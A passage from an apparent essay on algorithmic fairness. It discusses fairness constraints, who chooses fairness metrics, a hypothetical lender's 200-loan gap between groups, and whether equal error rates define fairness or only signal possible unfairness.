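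Constraints also do not commit anyone to a particular idea of fairness. Many training methods accept a range of statistics, and some Seldonian software lets users enter their own formula. A community could choose the rate, the groups and the tolerance, and engineers could enforce them. Raghavan describes early attempts to ask members of the public which measures they consider fair and to show designers the trade-offs.

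This freedom is limited because a formula can include only what someone has recorded, and the people affected rarely get to choose the formula. Weinberg gives an example from Ochigame's research on American insurance. When civil rights and feminist activists challenged the use of risk groups to set prices, insurers presented fairness as a complex technical matter. The argument shifted from whether companies should classify people by risk at all to whether their predictions were accurate. Publishing a number makes a system easier to challenge only if outsiders can also challenge the choice of what to measure.

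### Where the disagreement lies

The lender with perfect foresight illustrates the disagreement. By the standards of Hedden and Long, nobody in group B would have grounds to complain about its predictions, but B would still get 200 fewer loans than A.

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, objects that most definitions of fairness reflect the interests of the decision-maker, because they treat bias as a departure from maximum profit. A lender with perfect foresight would satisfy these definitions automatically, because it would make as much money as possible. Kasy proposes studying how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare, both between groups and within them.

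Whether the missing 200 loans are an injustice depends on why fewer people in B can repay. The gap may be harmless if B consists of young workers who will earn more in ten years, but it continues an old wrong if its members are poor because banks and schools excluded their parents. The lender's statistics would be the same in both cases, so choosing a better statistic cannot settle a dispute about history.

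People who agree that the gap is unjust can still disagree about who should correct it. If the lender closed it without refusing anyone in A who would repay, it would lose money and leave 200 people in B with debts they could not pay. Grants or better-paid jobs would help those people more, but a government is better placed than a lender to provide them. An employer choosing whom to interview is in a different position, because an extra interview costs little and rarely harms the candidate. Hedden suggests that public bodies may have a stronger duty than private companies to reduce inequality.

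It also matters whether a measure defines fairness or only warns of unfairness. Hedden's coins are a convincing reason to deny that equal error rates define fairness. If equal rates did define it, a court with unequal rates would be acting unfairly whatever explanation it gave. If unequal rates are a warning, the court has to investigate and may find a good explanation. US employment law treats the four-fifths rule in roughly this way, since a low ratio can prompt an inquiry but does not decide the case.

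A warning is useful only if someone has to respond to it. A company that investigates itself can nearly always find an innocent explanation for a gap, especially when closing it would be expensive. So even someone who does not believe that equal rates define fairness can have a good reason to support a fixed limit on the gap, if the alternative is to trust the company's own explanation.
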